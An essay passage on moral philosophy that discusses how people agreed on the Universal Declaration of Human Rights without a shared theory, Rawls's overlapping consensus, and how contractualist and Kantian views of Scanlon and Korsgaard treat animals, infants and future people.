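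People may be able to agree on rules without agreeing on a theory. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

An early version of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights stated that human beings were endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience, and Brazil wanted to add that they were made in the image of God. After a debate, the delegates left out both God and nature. The final text states that all human beings are born free and equal and are "endowed with reason and conscience", without specifying who or what endowed them. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, did much to keep the document religiously neutral, as Roth describes in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*. De Baets (2026) finds that natural law still influenced the Declaration's view of the past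 but did not determine it.

Delegates also changed the content. Those from India, the Dominican Republic and Denmark got "all men" replaced with "all human beings", according to openDemocracy's *How human rights went global*. Saudi Arabia objected to equal rights in marriage and to the right to change one's religion, and it abstained from the final vote. The other abstentions came from South Africa and the Soviet bloc. So the delegates still disagreed about some of the rights, even though they had left the source of rights unstated.

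The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known description of this kind of agreement, which *Jacques Maritain on Anti-Semitism and Human Rights* (Lorenzini, 2018) quotes as "We agree about the rights, providing we aren't asked why". Maritain himself thought that rights came from natural law and ultimately from God, and that this was the only correct justification. But he believed that trying to agree on a justification would either impose one group's dogma on the others or divide the groups permanently.

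In *Man and the State* (1951), Maritain places the remark at a meeting of the French national commission for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture. Popular accounts often connect it with the drafting of the Declaration, and Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* places it at a drafting session. The historian Samuel Moyn, interviewed in Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights*, explains that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration.

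Maritain wrote the introduction to a book of replies to a UNESCO survey on the philosophical basis of human rights. The American anthropologist Mark Goodale went through the archives and describes the survey in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In the spring of 1947, UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies. A committee of experts reported on them to the UN's Commission on Human Rights, which was responsible for the Declaration. Most of the commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey, and that December the commission voted eight to four not to circulate the report or use it in drafting. Goodale's account differs from that of some later writers, who took the survey as proof that every culture already shared the Declaration's principles.

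The replies also agreed less than the legend suggests. The British critic Herbert Read answered that rights and freedoms did not seem to exist on a universal scale. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to take part because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. Goodale concludes in *Letters to the Contrary* that it is implausible to say the survey demonstrated that human rights are universal.

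This weakens the historical evidence but not Maritain's point, since the delegates agreed on a text without agreeing on why it was true. But they represented governments, and much of Asia and Africa was still under colonial rule. Governments can also sign for reasons of their own. Roosevelt (1948), in *The Promise of Human Rights*, recalls that the Soviet delegate had no authority to vote on an unfinished draft and took little part in the early discussion.

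In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls explained how such an agreement could be more than a convenient truce. In what he calls an "overlapping consensus", people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons of their own. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she believes faith is worthless unless it is free, and a follower of Kant because he believes people have a right to direct their own lives. They would keep to the principles even if they gained the power to break them. In sixteenth-century Europe, by contrast, Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only as long as neither side was strong enough to win.

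Rawls meant the overlapping consensus to cover only the basic rules of a society, and to include only people willing to live with others on fair terms. It leaves out someone who thinks God requires the state to punish heretics. People who accept the same words for different reasons may also apply them differently. The delegates drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could all endorse a right to life as long as it left open whose life it covered. Charles Malik, the Lebanese delegate, wanted the right to begin at conception, but his colleagues did not adopt this.

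### Those who cannot take part

Rules that people agree on may be bad for those who had no part in the agreement. A hen cannot object to a principle that allows people to keep her in a cage. Infants can't object to rules that affect them either, and neither can people who will be born in 2200.

Exclusion is worst in theories that base morality on a bargain for mutual advantage. People gain by reaching agreements with others who could hurt or help them, but a hen can do little of either, so they have no reason to include her. Kant, Scanlon and Habermas do not rely on bargaining power, but they give a special role to beings who can will, reject or discuss principles, so they have to explain how morality covers anyone else.

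Parfit popularized a puzzle about future people. If a government decides to burn coal for another fifty years, its decision will affect where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries almost no one alive would have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, none of them can complain that the policy made them worse off. Followers of Scanlon can answer that complaints belong to positions rather than particular people, so whoever lives in a ruined climate has a generic reason to object to a principle that permits ruining it. This seems sensible, though it requires giving weight to people's complaints about a policy without which they would not exist.

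Scanlon includes infants because an infant is an early stage in the life of someone who will normally come to assess reasons. He also includes human beings who will never be able to assess reasons, because he thinks being born to human parents is a strong enough tie to give others reason to treat them like everyone else.

He considers two ways to account for animals. One is to imagine a trustee for each animal who can reject principles on its behalf, as a guardian does for a child. The other, which he finds more plausible for most animals, is to say that his theory covers only the part of morality about what people owe to each other. On this second view, an animal's pain is still bad, and people have good reason to prevent it. Someone who tortures a cat does something seriously wrong, but does not break a principle that the cat was entitled to reject.

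Scanlon is honest about the limits of his theory, but he leaves open how much an animal's pain counts when it conflicts with what people want. His procedure compares only people's complaints, so it offers no way to weigh a diner's wish for cheap eggs against the hen's suffering unless a trustee represents the hen.

Korsgaard gives animals a more secure place. Kant held that people have no duties to animals, only duties to themselves that concern animals, such as not becoming callous. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that he conflated two ways of being an end in oneself. Only rational beings can make moral laws, but those laws can also protect beings that cannot make them. When people decide to avoid pain or find food, they assume that their own good matters. Much of this good belongs to them as animals rather than as rational beings. If it matters because it is the good of a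 creature for whom things can go well or badly, then the good of other animals, such as hens, matters too.

Her argument has the same weak point as her earlier one about other people, since a borrower who is not moved by what is good for the lender will hardly be moved by what is good for a hen. But someone who accepts that other people's pain matters has to explain why the hen's does not, which is much harder.

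### Reasoning by humans and reasoning for humans

Sentientists hold that every sentient being matters morally for its own sake, and that nothing else does. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer developed the idea in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that people who give less weight to an animal's pain just because of its species make the same kind of mistake as racists, since species, like race, has no bearing on how much the pain hurts.

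The usual argument for this is that no other criterion for moral standing works. If moral standing requires reason, then infants and some people with severe mental disabilities don't have it. If it requires only being human, they all have it, but the criterion looks arbitrary. Scanlon answers that people have a special tie to anyone born to human parents. That tie is a good reason to care about a disabled child, but not to care less about a pig, just as loving one's own children doesn't justify hurting other people's.

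The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that it is not irrational for human beings to take their own side. He imagined benevolent and clever aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without human beings, and he thought that anyone who agreed and helped them would be a traitor. His argument is persuasive when the survival of humanity is at stake, but hardly anyone needs to cage hens to survive. Williams himself thought that people should care about animal suffering, but that they did not have to take a point of view outside humanity to do so.

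It is also uncertain where the sentientist line falls. Of the 1,092 philosophers who answered a PhilPapers survey question about which groups include conscious members, 89% accepted or leaned towards including cats, 84% newborn babies, 65% fish, 35% flies and 24% worms. Followers of Leopold raise a different objection, that forests and species matter in themselves although they feel nothing. PhilPeople also reports that 51% of those who answered a question about environmental ethics favoured a view that is not centred on human beings, while 42% favoured one that is. The 51% presumably includes both sentientists and followers of Leopold.

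People can reason about others as well as themselves, so all this isn't necessarily the objection to human reasoning that critics of human-centred ethics sometimes take it to be. Judges decide cases about babies, and the students who gave up meat after a philosophy class reached that decision by thinking about animals. Bentham, Singer and Korsgaard all used human reasoning to argue that other creatures matter. People who find God's concern for animals in scripture also use human reasoning, since they have to interpret the text.

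People can reason badly about those who can't answer back. Kant's remarks about race show how easily a thinker can overlook people he never has to face, and those people could at least write books, which animals can't do. In 2010 Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave people either dried beef or cashew nuts to eat, then asked them about animals in a seemingly separate study. Those who had eaten the beef thought fewer animals deserved moral concern and gave cows a lower moral status. A lifetime of habit or a job on a farm is a much stronger influence than a single snack.

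Appointing someone to speak for those who are absent may help a group consider their interests. In a Japanese experiment that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three divided money between themselves and the groups that came after them. Without special instructions, 28% of groups chose the option that left more for their successors. When one member had to represent the later groups, 60% did. Representing hens would be harder, because people can guess what their successors will want but would have to find out what living in a cage is like for a hen.
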